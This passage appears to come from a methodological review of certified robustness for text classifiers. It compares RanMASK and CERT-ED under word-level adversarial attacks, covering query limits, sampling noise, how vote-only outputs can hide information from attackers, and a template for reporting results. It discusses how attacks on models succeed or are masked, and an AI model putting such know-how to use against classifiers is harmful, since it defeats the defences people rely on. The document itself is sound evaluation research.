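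RanMASK's accuracy under the Clare attack was 77.3%, but this doesn't show that it is the more robust of the two smoothed classifiers, because Clare made only about half as many queries to it in the time allowed. Huang and colleagues counted every Clare attack that reached the limit of ten minutes or 10,000 queries as a failure, which can make an attack result meaningless. On the long articles of SatNews, every Clare attack on the two classifiers ran out of time, so their accuracies under attack, 93.2% and 91.2%, are just their accuracies on unaltered texts.

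The transfer attacks in *CERT-ED* test the two defences more equally. *CERT-ED* first attacked an unprotected classifier, then ran both defences on the altered texts that had fooled it. The order reversed on the AG-News texts altered by Clare, where the deletion classifier was marginally better than RanMASK. But transfer attacks are weaker because the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

A smoothed classifier can also look less robust than it is. To save time, both papers used only 100 copies per query during attacks. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one has a true vote share of 60%. A sample of 100 copies then gives the wrong label a majority about 1.7% of the time. An attack that tries 100 input variants with this vote share, drawing new copies for each, has an 82% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, although the exact smoothed classifier is right on all of them.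 Researchers should therefore rerun each successful attack with several thousand copies before counting it.

### Why a vote can flatter a defence

Attack programs such as TextFooler change one word at a time and measure how the classifier's score changes. They get little information from a smoothed classifier that reports only the share of votes for each label. Suppose the base model gives "sports" a score of 0.99 on every masked copy, and changing one word lowers this to 0.80 on the tenth of the copies that show the word. The average score falls from 0.99 to 0.971, so an attacker who can see it learns that the word matters. The share of votes stays the same, because the base model still labels every copy "sports".

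Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK with both kinds of output and acknowledge that voting can mislead attacks of this kind. The table shows accuracy under attack on AG-News at a 90% masking rate, with the results from *CERT-ED* in the last column.

| Attack | Average scores | Votes | Rerun for *CERT-ED* |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 42.7% | 55.1% | 48.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 30.0% | 41.1% | 45.1% |
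| DeepWordBug | 45.4% | 57.5% | 47.7% |

Voting adds 11 to 12 percentage points to accuracy under attack, while accuracy on unaltered texts rises by about two points or less. Some of the gain may be real, since averaging scores and counting votes give different classifiers. But part of it probably comes from attacks that failed for lack of information, a problem that doesn't affect the certified radius. A fair test would run the attack on the average scores and then submit the texts it finds to the voting classifier.

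The last column shows that attack results vary between papers as much as certified ones do. With about 1,000 texts in each test, chance could explain differences of up to 4.4 points, but the gaps for TextFooler and DeepWordBug are 6.6 and 9.8 points. The time limit in *CERT-ED* can't explain these gaps, because it can only raise accuracy under attack, and the rerun's figures are lower.

Some papers report an attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified texts on which it succeeds. Accuracy under attack is accuracy on unaltered texts multiplied by one minus the success rate. For TextFooler against the voting version of RanMASK, this is $91.2\%\times(1-0.396)=55.1\%$.

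### What a paper should report

The template below lists the information readers need to answer the nine questions. The right-hand column gives the entries for *CERT-ED* on AG-News at a 90% deletion rate.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Kind of guarantee and failure probability | Holds with probability 95% for each text |
| Allowed changes and their unit | Any mix of inserted, deleted and substituted words, split at spaces |
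| Text that the radius refers to | The whole unaltered item |
| Certification rule, including any extra factor | The deletion formula, with no extra factor |
| Every step that processes the input before the vote | Random deletion only |
| Test texts and their lengths | All 7,600 items, with averages of 27, 35, 40 and 51 words in the four length groups |
| Base model and training | RoBERTa, trained on items with random deletions |
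| Smoothing rate and largest possible radius | 90%, 6 words |
| Sampling budget | 1,000 copies for the prediction and 4,000 for the bound |
| Accuracy on unaltered texts | 91.72% |
| Treatment of errors and abstentions | Radius of zero if the two batches disagree; for errors not stated, apparently zero |
| Certified accuracy at each radius | Plotted against the number of texts covered, so readers have to convert it |
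| For attacks: limits on edits, queries and time | No edit limit stated, 10,000 queries for Clare, ten minutes |
| For attacks: copies per query and type of output | 100 copies, with the classifier's confidence visible to the attacker |

A paper that reruns someone else's defence should fill in the same template for the rerun, because the missing entry for $\beta$ makes RanMASK's median of 4 hard to interpret. The file of individual results suggested earlier should also include the vote counts, so that readers can recompute every radius under a different $\beta$, a stricter $\alpha$ or a corrected loop without rerunning the model.
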